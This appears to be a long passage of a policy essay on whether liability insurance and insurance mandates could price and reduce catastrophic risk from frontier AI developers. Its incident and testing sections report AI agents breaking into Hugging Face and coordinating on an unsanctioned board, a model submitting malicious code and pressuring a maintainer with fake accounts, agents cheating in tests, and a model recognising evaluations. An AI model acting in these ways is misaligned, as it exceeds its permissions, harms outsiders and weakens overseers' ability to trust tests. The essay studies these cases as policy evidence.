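An independent auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but this helps the insurer only if the procedures prevent catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that experts agree on little beyond broad measures such as audits, testing and transparency. Auditors may also vary in quality. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the United Kingdom, few if any of which are certified by the national accreditation body.

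An auditor who can examine a model, its training records and internal incident reports will learn more than one who reads a policy manual. Trout and colleagues propose meaningfully lower premiums for developers who allow this access. They also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Private testers could not produce this information.

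Security is easier to connect to a particular kind of disaster, because a thief who copied a powerful model could try to remove its safeguards. An insurer could hire experts to test whether they could steal the model. Some technical protections also have a clear rationale. CaMeL, for example, separates the instructions an AI agent follows from the data it reads, which provides stronger guarantees against malicious text than a filter that tries to recognize it. An insurer could reasonably give credit for protections like these without waiting for losses. But they address only some routes to catastrophe, and the insurer would still have to judge how large the credit should be.

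### Incidents as near misses

Several incidents in 2026 may have been near misses. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

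In another test that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

These incidents show that AI systems can get around certain controls and act against outsiders, but they are much less useful to an underwriter for estimating how often this would cause a catastrophe. At three such incidents a year, the yearly risk would be about 3% if one in 100 became a catastrophe, but 0.003% if one in 100,000 did. A car insurer can use thousands of claims to check whether hard braking predicts crashes, but there are no AI catastrophes to use for a similar check.

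The UK institute also ran its test under conditions that differed from ordinary use, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Such a test can show what the model might do if the safeguards failed, but the insurer would also need to know how often they fail. The incidents can still help the insurer decide which controls to require.

Using incidents to set premiums could discourage developers from reporting them. A company that monitors its AI agents closely will find more misconduct than one that doesn't look, so a surcharge for each incident could penalize the more careful company. Employers have a similar incentive not to report injuries when claims raise their premiums.

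Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. This could help insurers understand the industry's risk, but they could not use anonymous reports to give one developer a discount. An insurer could instead require each developer to have a good system for detecting and investigating incidents, and promise not to raise the developer's premium because of what it reported.

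### Tests of how models behave

Behavioral tests find large differences between models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which showed how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
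| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An insurer could use results like these as a warning sign, but it would be hard to turn them into a price because no one knows how cheating on a test relates to the chance of a catastrophe. A capable model that rarely cheats could be more dangerous than a weak one that often does. Google's two results also differ by almost a factor of eight, so an insurer would have to decide which models to count and how to weight them.

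Scores become even harder to interpret when a model can recognize a test. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in the table, showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Its low score may still be accurate, but it is less certain that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

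Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it recognizes a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes half of the tests, its measured cheating rate is 5.5%. If a later version recognizes 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the model still cheats in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognize as tests. An insurer that gave a discount for the lower rate would reward better recognition of tests. The developer may not have intended that improvement, and may not know about it.

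Monitoring models during ordinary use would reduce this problem, as long as the models didn't behave differently when they knew they were being monitored. Insurers could also use unannounced tests that closely resemble real work. But both methods would mostly measure common misconduct, and a model might encounter circumstances that could lead to catastrophe only once in years of use.

### Checking the policy against nine criteria

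In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research organization, applied them to generative AI as a whole. It found the greatest problems with the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the difference between what insurers and customers know. It cautioned that rating a risk against these criteria is subjective.

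The result is somewhat different for a $2 billion policy covering one developer's catastrophic risk:

| Criterion | How the policy does |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Uncertain, because attackers adapt and the developer's own decisions change the risk |
| Maximum possible loss | Acceptable for an insurer that can pay $2 billion, though the harm could be much greater |
| Average loss | Easier than usual, because most covered catastrophes would reach the limit |
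| Loss frequency | Fails, because there are no comparable losses from which to estimate it |
| Equal information | Fails unless the developer gives the insurer extensive access |
| Adequate premium | Possible, though the price would consist mostly of loading |
| Acceptable limit | Doubtful, because the market may fail much above $500 million |
| Consistency with public policy | Probably acceptable if the policy compensates victims and does not encourage carelessness |
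| Legal permissibility | Probably lawful, but the developer's liability is unclear |

The Geneva Association expects ordinary losses from generative AI to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to estimate them. Waiting for more losses is not a desirable way to price catastrophic risk. A developer and its insurer can do more about unequal information than about the scarcity of loss data. For example, they can agree to regular audits, which might also reduce the loading (the amount added to the premium above expected losses).

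Insurers can still price a risk that fails some of these criteria. They sold nuclear cover with almost no loss record, and charging more can compensate for much uncertainty. But a premium high enough to protect the insurer may be a poor measure of whether one developer is safer than another.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts and Trout's reply

Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurers to base AI premiums on a company's size and industry, as cyber insurers mostly do. Insurers lack incident data and technical staff, and they may not want to pay for thorough assessments while competing for customers. Developers would then learn that investing in safety hardly changes their premiums.

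Some of these obstacles would matter less for frontier developers. An insurer that collected a $200 million premium could spend $5 million, or only 2.5% of it, on examining the developer. With so few customers and so much at risk, the insurer would also have a strong reason to hire experts. But neither money nor staff would supply the missing evidence about which safeguards prevent catastrophes, so Schwarcz and Wolff's case remains strong on that point.

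Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that require companies to test their systems and report harms, though they accept that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Better reporting would also help insurers, so a government that agreed with them could still give insurance a role.

Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be difficult, and relies partly on the argument that crude premiums would still rise with the scale of deployment. This argument is weaker for a policy with a fixed limit. Suppose a developer insured for up to $2 billion doubles its sales, and this doubles its yearly risk of a loss that large from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The insurer's expected loss rises by only $2 million. The much larger cost of capital hardly changes, because the insurer still has to be able to pay $2 billion.

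Sales also don't capture all of the risk. A thief could steal a model before its release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation. A premium based on activity would need to count training and internal use as well as use by customers. Trout suggests that the required amount of cover could increase with activity if a mandate included smaller developers. Applying that rule to all developers would make the premium respond more strongly to growth.

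Trout's reply is stronger for conditions of cover, which are easier to set than discounts. An insurer could, for example, require strong protection against model theft or the ability to shut down a group of agents quickly, without knowing whether these measures cut the risk by 10% or 50%.

### Harms that no payment can follow

If a catastrophe does $100 billion of harm and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A $2 billion policy covers only $2 million of that. Halving the risk would save society $50 million a year in expected harm, but would save the insurer only $1 million a year in expected claims.

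Raising the limit would narrow this gap, but only for harms that the developer and any plausible insurer could pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so the developer would have no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster.

In the extreme case of human extinction, an insurer could promise any sum without increasing its expected payments, because no one would be left to claim. The risk of extinction therefore adds nothing to an actuarially calculated premium, and a precaution that prevented only extinction would earn no discount.

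Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that insuring related risks may help control the risk of it. This is plausible where the same precaution addresses both. Better protection against model theft, for example, could prevent a $5 billion cyberattack as well as something much worse, and an insurer would have reason to require it because of the cyberattack. But a developer might also lower its premium by preventing common kinds of misuse while doing nothing to avoid losing control of a highly capable system. Whether Reti and Weil's bonds would reduce the chance of extinction, as they claim, depends on how far the index rewards precautions against both kinds of harm.

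Courts could also make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Noema's article proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, and Trout and colleagues describe a version that would apply to near misses. Suppose an AI accident did $10 million of harm, and a court found that it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The court could add $1 billion in damages, the expected value of the larger harm. If liability insurance covered these damages, insurers would have a reason to care about disasters they could never pay for. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a rare event, which underwriters also find difficult, and for extinction it would also have to put a value on the loss of everyone.

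## Proposals to make AI developers insure

AI developers have little reason to buy much catastrophe insurance voluntarily. A policy would probably cost far more than its expected payout, and much of that payout would go to victims whom a bankrupt developer could not have paid. Several writers therefore want the law to require developers to insure. Trout argues that such a law would do little good unless it correctly specified who must buy insurance, which dangers it must cover, up to what limits, and which insurers may provide it.

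### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two designs:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
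| With whom | Almost any insurer, including the firm's own captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no captive owned by a single firm |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers that specialize in unusual risks would compete for customers. They would do little modeling in advance and would adjust their prices as claims came in. The largest developers would use their own captives, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. An industry insider told Trout that if the law forbade this but kept the limit at $100 million, an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophes. Trout expects businesses to get a clearer idea of which AI losses their policies cover, but doubts that much else would change.

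Under the narrow mandate, Trout expects the insurer to model the risk in advance and study each developer closely, because it could lose $2 billion on a single customer.

But $2 billion is small compared with what the largest developers own. Anthropic, for example, reported $131 billion on hand, so the judgment-proof argument for compulsory cover hardly applies to it at that limit. For rich developers, Trout's case depends more on other problems. Developers are racing each other for customers, rivals share the benefits of any one company's safety research, and founders may be overconfident. An outside insurer might counteract these problems, but Trout does not estimate by how much.

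### Who would supply $2 billion of cover

Trout's estimate that private insurers would not offer much more than $500 million of coverage is plausible. Insurers have no record of losses from AI catastrophes and almost no relevant case law, and they could spread a huge loss across only a few customers. Even the American nuclear insurance pool offers only $500 million per site.

Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return surpluses to its members, fund safety research and borrow engineers from them, as the nuclear industry does. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, adds that the mutual could enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Dattani and Trout both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

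A mutual would still need enough money to pay a large claim. Suppose five developers each pay $100 million a year into a mutual that promises $2 billion of cover. If one causes a $2 billion loss at the end of the first year and goes bankrupt, the mutual has only $500 million, and the other four owe $375 million each. That gives members a strong reason to watch each other. But a catastrophe could frighten investors away from the whole industry, so the members might have to pay when they could least afford it.

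The members might also share an interest in weak standards. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company's care by what its industry normally does. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry could then save money by not developing better precautions, because courts would come to expect them of everyone. Strict liability would remove this incentive.

Trout proposes that if developers do not form a mutual, the government should create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, but the threat of one might persuade developers to cooperate. In a later article, Trout suggests trying a voluntary mutual first and requiring one only if that fails. The government would mainly need to signal that it did not object to the voluntary mutual. Federal law already exempts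 insurers from many antitrust rules, although the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a rival developer.

### Insurers or auditors as overseers

Many American proposals rely on independent verification organizations instead of insurers. A government would license these private auditors to check developers against its safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a lenient agency. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but only if it had the expertise to recognize leniency. Proponents turned to verifiers because they thought governments lacked that expertise.

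Weil would give the verifier's job to a liability insurer, which could hire the same experts but would lose money if they missed a danger. The insurer would reassess developers when they began a major training run or decided to release a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge whether a particular model was safe.

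Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a respected American product tester that manufacturers pay. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it during the decades when it earned its reputation. People who buy a toaster are also usually the ones it might burn, so they reward manufacturers for serious testing. However, a cyberattack by a rogue AI system could harm people who had never used the system.

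CSIS defends the verifiers in a report paid for by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model. It says that verifiers would need a public license, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. It also says that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk.

The rules on shares and jobs are useful but don't address Weil's main concern, because the developer would still decide who gets the fee. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require yearly reports on whether the audit industry stays independent. Those reports might reveal the problem without correcting it.

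Developers could also shop for a lenient insurer. Weil argues that an insurer that charges too little pays for the mistake in claims. Claims can correct the underpricing of common losses, but an insurer that badly underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe could go decades without one. Weil accepts that premiums would provide little information about the most extreme risks, and would require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones. Under this proposal, the government would continue to oversee those risks.

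Trout's single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition that Weil relies on to keep prices accurate. Trout's approach seems better for catastrophes, because competition would do little to correct the price of insuring them. Under either approach, the insurer could hire a licensed verifier itself, so that the verifier's client would want to hear about problems.

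### A federal backstop

CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes, but to wait for better incident data before authorizing it. As with nuclear power, private insurers would pay first, developers would jointly pay the next part, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS mentions about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions, attributing both figures to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues cite similar figures for nuclear power and describe the proportions in their AI diagram as only illustrative.

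Congress would have to decide which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. This would be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because one model's failure could appear as separate losses at thousands of businesses.

Suppose insurers pay the first $500 million and developers together pay the next $20 billion. If a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the savings from halving that chance are:

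| Who pays | Share of the loss | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million |
| Frontier developers jointly | $20 billion | $10 million |
| The government | $79.5 billion | $39.75 million |

The government would get about 80% of the benefit. It would get all of the benefit from a precaution that cut the harm to $50 billion without making the catastrophe less likely. How much moral hazard this creates depends on what the developer would have to pay without the backstop. A developer with $5 billion could never have paid the government's share, so its incentives would change little, but one with $130 billion might have had to pay most of it.

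CSIS reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, doubt that a backstop is needed because they expect fears about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But in this example, the government's promise is worth $79.5 million a year even if no catastrophe ever happens, so it is a subsidy if developers get it for free.

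Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism insurance program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They also argue that people already expect the government to step in after a disaster, so a formal backstop could improve matters if developers had to pay for it and meet security requirements. The government would then have to estimate the same risk that insurers find hard to price. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help.

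### What the law requires so far

None of the main American, European and Chinese measures described here appears to require AI developers to carry insurance, although a less prominent bill might. They regulate safety, change who is liable or encourage insurers to offer cover:

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and New York frontier AI laws | Enacted | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits |
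| Connecticut verifier pilot | Enacted, starts in July 2027 | Voluntary verification that can help a company in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Audits by licensed verifiers |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Federal product liability claims |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | A liability shield for developers that meet transparency rules |
| Illinois Senate Bill 3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | A liability shield for catastrophic harm |
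| European Union's revised Product Liability Directive | Adopted in 2024 | Product liability for software and AI |
| Chinese insurance guidelines | Issued in March 2026 | Government support for AI insurance |

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists a Virginia measure that orders a study of verifiers. Weil thinks Congress could add insurance by amending the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which does not include it.

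Other measures would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would allow product liability claims against developers and deployers (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

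*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, is the strictest liability proposal among these. It would make frontier developers pay without proof of fault if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute's summary does not include a duty to insure, so a developer could still owe far more than its assets would cover.

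Liability shields would undermine an insurance mandate, because a liability policy doesn't pay out when the developer isn't liable. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a shield that would depend on transparency. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois shield, which would apply to disasters of roughly the size covered by the model bill.

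The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The revised product liability rules remain, but CSIS expects them to produce few successful claims this decade. China has gone furthest in promoting AI insurance. Its guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, with pilot schemes in three regions. According to CSIS, the guidelines are meant to speed up adoption and do not require developers to buy insurance.

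### Objections to a mandate

An insurance mandate becomes a ban if no insurer sells the required policy. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most major ports would not admit uninsured tankers, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, the system is working. This is reasonable when the premium reflects the developer's own risk. But if insurers refuse to sell $2 billion of cover at any price, careful developers must stop along with careless ones. A government could avoid this by setting up the compulsory pool first, or by starting with a limit that insurers already offer and raising it gradually.

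Insurers might also lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence, and notes that courts often award more against insured defendants. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI mutual would belong to the developers, and at least one of them, OpenAI, has already sought to limit liability by supporting the Illinois shield.

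Private oversight may also discourage governments from developing their own expertise. Trout takes this worry seriously but points out that insurers have lobbied for safety laws such as airbag requirements and sometimes develop rules that governments later adopt. Governments would still need people who understand the harms above an insurer's policy limit.

An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The U.S. Senate text of the AI LEAD Act would make foreign AI providers register in the United States, and an insurance law could similarly require them to have insurance before selling there. This could work for a company that sells access to its model, because American businesses could refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier. It would work less well for a developer that published its model's weights for free. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold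 such a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, but victims might struggle to collect from a company with no American assets.

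## Whether premiums would be large enough to change a developer's decisions

If a developer had to buy catastrophe cover with a $2 billion limit, the total premium would affect whether it builds frontier models and how many, while the discount for good safety practices would affect how carefully it builds them. At 8% of that limit, the middle of the range that Trout heard from insurers, the premium would be $160 million a year. A 30% discount would save the developer $48 million a year.

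Both percentages are assumptions, because no insurer appears to sell such a policy. The 30% is also generous, since halving even a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a full payout would cut the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million a year.

### The premium in a developer's budget

More of Anthropic's finances are public than usual because of its planned share offering. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The table multiplies these dollar amounts by four to annualize them.

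Safety spending is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives a share for one week but no dollar amount. The last row relies on a guess that research and development takes half of Anthropic's computing.

| Anthropic, yearly rate | Amount | Premium as a share | Safety credit as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67 billion | 0.24% | 0.07% |
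| Computing and infrastructure | $40 billion | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $7.4 billion | 2.2% | 0.65% |
| Computing for safety work (guess) | $1.2 billion | 13% | 4% |

The safety row excludes salaries. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less computing than training, so the 6% is a poor measure of total effort (reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

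Anthropic takes in $48 million in about six hours. The premium is more significant relative to its operating result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which half a year's premium would have increased by 12%. Even so, a company growing this fast would be unlikely to stop developing frontier models to save $160 million.

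The total premium would matter much more to a newcomer. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so the same premium would have added 37% to that bill. A flat requirement could therefore keep small companies out of frontier development while barely restraining the leaders. It would also restrain the leaders less as their spending grows. If Anthropic's computing costs keep quadrupling annually, the premium will fall from 0.4% of those costs to 0.1% in a year unless the limit rises.

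### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

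The announcement gives no dollar cost for the delay, but we can calculate the highest cost that a safety credit would cover. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. The last column of the table assumes that insurers would still charge 8% for much higher limits.

| Assumed cost of the delay | Share of six weeks' revenue | Credit needed on a $160 million premium | Limit at which a 30% credit would pay for it |
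|---|---|---|---|
| $48 million | 0.6% | 30% | $2 billion |
| $160 million | 2% | 100% | $6.7 billion |
| $390 million | 5% | 244% | $16 billion |
| $1 billion | 13% | 625% | $42 billion |

If the delay cost more than 2% of six weeks' revenue, a year of free insurance would not make up for it. A credit that lasted three years would be worth three times as much, but a developer could count on that only if it expected the insurer to value the delay for all three years.

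The delay may have cost little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, a credit could have covered the cost of the delay, but the delay would also have changed less.

Anthropic went ahead without any known discount, so it must have thought other reasons justified the cost. If the delay cost $390 million, a $48 million credit would have changed the decision only if Anthropic valued those reasons at between $342 million and $390 million.

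According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made similar choices after its agents broke into Hugging Face and an unreleased model scored unexpectedly well on internal tests. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. At that rate, a $48 million credit would pay for monitoring $240 million of computing a year, which is about what Anthropic spends in two days.

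The credit would more easily cover smaller precautions. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them, according to IT之家. Reviewing 5,000 a week, at half an hour each, would take about 63 full-time reviewers. At $200,000 a year per reviewer, that would cost about $12.5 million a year, or about a quarter of the credit. But Anthropic could easily afford this, so cost is probably not the obstacle, and a firm request from the insurer might work as well as a discount.

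Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. No plausible insurance discount would be large enough to compensate a company for slowing down for years while its rivals did not.

### What keeps premiums low

The policy limit caps premiums most directly, because an insurer cannot charge for losses it will never pay. A $2 billion limit would be about 2% of what the Fukushima disaster has cost in damages to the public, and about 0.01% of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.

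Much higher limits would require capital that insurers may not be able to raise. Reinsurers have hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, but the same money has to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks, so they can risk only a small part of it on any one cause. After the September 11 attacks, they stopped covering terrorism in many policies. If the annual premium were 8% of the cover, $100 billion of cover would cost one developer $8 billion a year, more than Anthropic's operating profit. If the yearly chance of a full payout were 1 in 1,000, expected claims would account for only $100 million of that premium.

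Limited liability usually protects shareholders' other wealth from a judgment against the company, so a developer has less reason to insure against losses larger than its assets. Lawmakers can offset this by requiring insurance, but only up to the coverage limit they set.

Courts also leave some harm uncompensated. If someone uses an AI system in an attack that closes a port, American courts will generally not make the developer pay businesses that lost sales because their goods arrived late but suffered no injury or damage to their own property. Weil points out that courts might not be working at all after the worst catastrophes. A liability premium leaves out these losses even if the policy has no limit.

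A small premium can still be large enough. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, halving the risk was worth $50 million a year to society, close to the $48 million credit. That match is a coincidence and doesn't hold for larger disasters. For an equally likely $16 trillion catastrophe, halving the risk is worth $8 billion a year. A delay that cost $390 million would then be worthwhile even if it cut one year's risk by only 2.5%, but the credit would cover only about an eighth of that cost.

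### Higher limits

Raising the required limit would increase both the premium and the credit, but Trout notes that more cover could also increase moral hazard. A developer with $131 billion on hand, as Anthropic had, could pay a $20 billion judgment itself, so it has a direct reason to prevent one. If the law made it insure the whole amount, that reason would be replaced by a discount that the insurer might set badly. A deductible in the billions would keep some of the developer's own money at stake.

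Higher insurance limits help victims most when the developer could not have paid their claims itself. For the richest companies, the limit would have to exceed their own assets before it made more money available to victims, and insurers are least able to supply cover on that scale.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, which here means smaller accidents that cause compensable harm and reveal a risk of much worse harm.

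Let *H* be the harm that no one could pay for, *p* the yearly chance of it, and *q* the yearly chance that the same practices lead to a smaller accident that reaches court. To make the developer bear the cost of the greater risk, the award for each accident should be:

*Damages = pH / q*

If a $1 trillion harm has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and an accident that leads to an award happens once every 20 years, the award is $2 billion. The developer's expected bill is $100 million a year, equal to the expected yearly harm. A precaution that halved the chances of both the harm and the accident would save the developer $50 million a year, slightly more than the full safety credit.

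The award would be accurate only if the court estimated *p* accurately. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the award would be ten times too high. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award for an accident that did $10 million of harm would therefore usually have to stay below $100 million. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so an award there would have to influence the developer directly rather than through its premium.

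Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. And some of the most informative incidents would produce no award because they harmed no one. The UK AI Security Institute found no harm from the test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, so there may have been nobody with grounds to sue.

Punitive damages might work best for accidents that a court can link to a worse one that could happen. Weil argues that the Hugging Face breach exposed weakened safeguards and poor containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. A court could accept this argument and still have no good basis for choosing between $100 million and $10 billion in punitive damages.

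### Making rivals share the bill

Weil's other proposal for losses beyond the reach of insurance is to make every frontier developer liable for a share of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. The effect depends on who pays first. Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing $200 billion of harm. Halving that chance would save them these amounts each year:

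| Rule | The developer at risk | Each of its four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $50 million | Nothing |
| It pays all it can and rivals split the rest | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| All five pay equal shares | $20 million | $20 million |

Equal shares would weaken a rich developer's own incentive to take precautions, as they do for nuclear operators. The middle rule avoids this and pays victims in full, but it doesn't strengthen the developer's incentive, because the developer would lose everything either way. Only its rivals gain an extra incentive, and they would have to find some way to influence the developer.

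Nuclear operators monitor one another through peer inspections, but AI developers compete much more directly and guard their training methods, so they may refuse to let rivals inspect them. Each of the four developers might also leave the monitoring to the others, since all would benefit from one company's vigilance. If the group hired an outside inspector, the companies could protect their trade secrets and share the cost.

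Shared liability is unfair to a careful company that has to pay for harm caused by a reckless one. It could bankrupt several developers at once if a catastrophe also destroyed the value of their shares. A developer with few assets would add to the others' risk while contributing little money, so the others would have a reason to keep small competitors out.

### Refusing to insure

An insurer may influence a developer more by refusing to sell it a policy than by setting the price. If the law barred uninsured developers from selling access to their models, a week without insurance would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue, or 27 times the yearly safety credit.

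A threat that large can be hard to carry out. Thousands of businesses would lose a service they depend on, and politicians would press the insurer to relent. In Florida, the federal flood program paused its withdrawal of a 25% discount after about a week, even though far less was at stake.

A narrower refusal is more believable. The insurer could keep covering the developer's existing models but exclude the next training run until the developer improved its security. This would resemble the delay Anthropic imposed on itself. The insurer would only have to judge that the existing security was inadequate and could feasibly be improved.

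Inspection could help an insurer judge a developer's risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. An insurer could send inspectors or ask to see what the evaluators find. Involving an insurer would help because it could withhold cover if the developer ignored a serious problem, although a developer that feared this might show its inspectors less.

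Without a legal requirement to carry insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover Anthropic would have little effect on it. Anthropic could set aside $2 billion, or 1.5% of its cash, and save the $160 million premium. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, its expected loss on that layer would be $2 million a year. A legal requirement would have the same weakness if it let the developer insure itself or use a captive insurer.

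Some of the developer's business partners, such as large customers, could still insist on proof of outside insurance before signing a contract. Amodei says that customers, like job applicants, sometimes push companies to match a rival's responsible practices. But customers mainly care about their own losses, so they might be satisfied with a policy that covers outages and excludes biological weapons.

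Lenders have a different interest, because a ruinous judgment could leave a developer unable to repay them. They may gain influence as developers borrow to build data centers. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it borrowed part of that money, its lenders could require liability cover in the loan contract, just as a mortgage lender requires fire insurance. But a lender that could seize a data center if the developer defaulted would worry less about a catastrophe elsewhere. And $2 billion of cover would do little to reassure lenders to a company that already has $131 billion.

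Insurers may have more influence over the people who run the company. Directors' and officers' insurance helps protect executives and board members from paying legal claims themselves, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses rising costs for this cover. A rich company can usually reimburse its directors, but not after a catastrophe has bankrupted it. If insurers refused to cover directors who approved a training run without adequate security, directors might object to such a run even though the company could easily bear the risk.
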